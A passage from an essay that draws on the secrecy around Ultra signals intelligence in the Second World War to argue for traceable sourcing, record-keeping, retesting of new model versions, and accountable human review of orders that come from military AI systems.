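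Most of the techniques used to hide Ultra would do harm if applied to AI systems. Armed forces have reasons to keep an AI system's data and weaknesses from an enemy, as Laird notes, but they can do so without deceiving their own officers about where an estimate came from. An officer who thinks a machine's conclusion came from a patrol will treat the machine's own report of it as independent confirmation. Quietly correcting other people's summaries would cause the same confusion. Headquarters also destroyed their copies of Ultra signals after use, whereas an investigator looking into a mistaken strike would need to know what the system displayed, which version was running and who approved the result.

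Personal trust, such as Patton's in Helfers or Tovey's in Hinsley, will not transfer easily either. When a developer replaces a model with a new version, the name may stay the same, but part of the old version's record no longer applies. The staff would have to test the new version before relying on it, much as officers should have reconsidered Ultra when the Germans went back to land-lines.

People who did not receive Ultra obeyed orders based on it without knowing the reasons, but their example supports following an AI system's direction only when an officer higher up can state the grounds for the order. A battalion could follow an unexplained order that originated in an AI system, as a convoy took a new course from the Admiralty, if someone at headquarters had examined the evidence and would cancel the order if the evidence changed. If headquarters knew only that the system had recommended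 the move, the battalion commander would have nobody to ask for the reasons, and his superiors should tell him so before he sets out.
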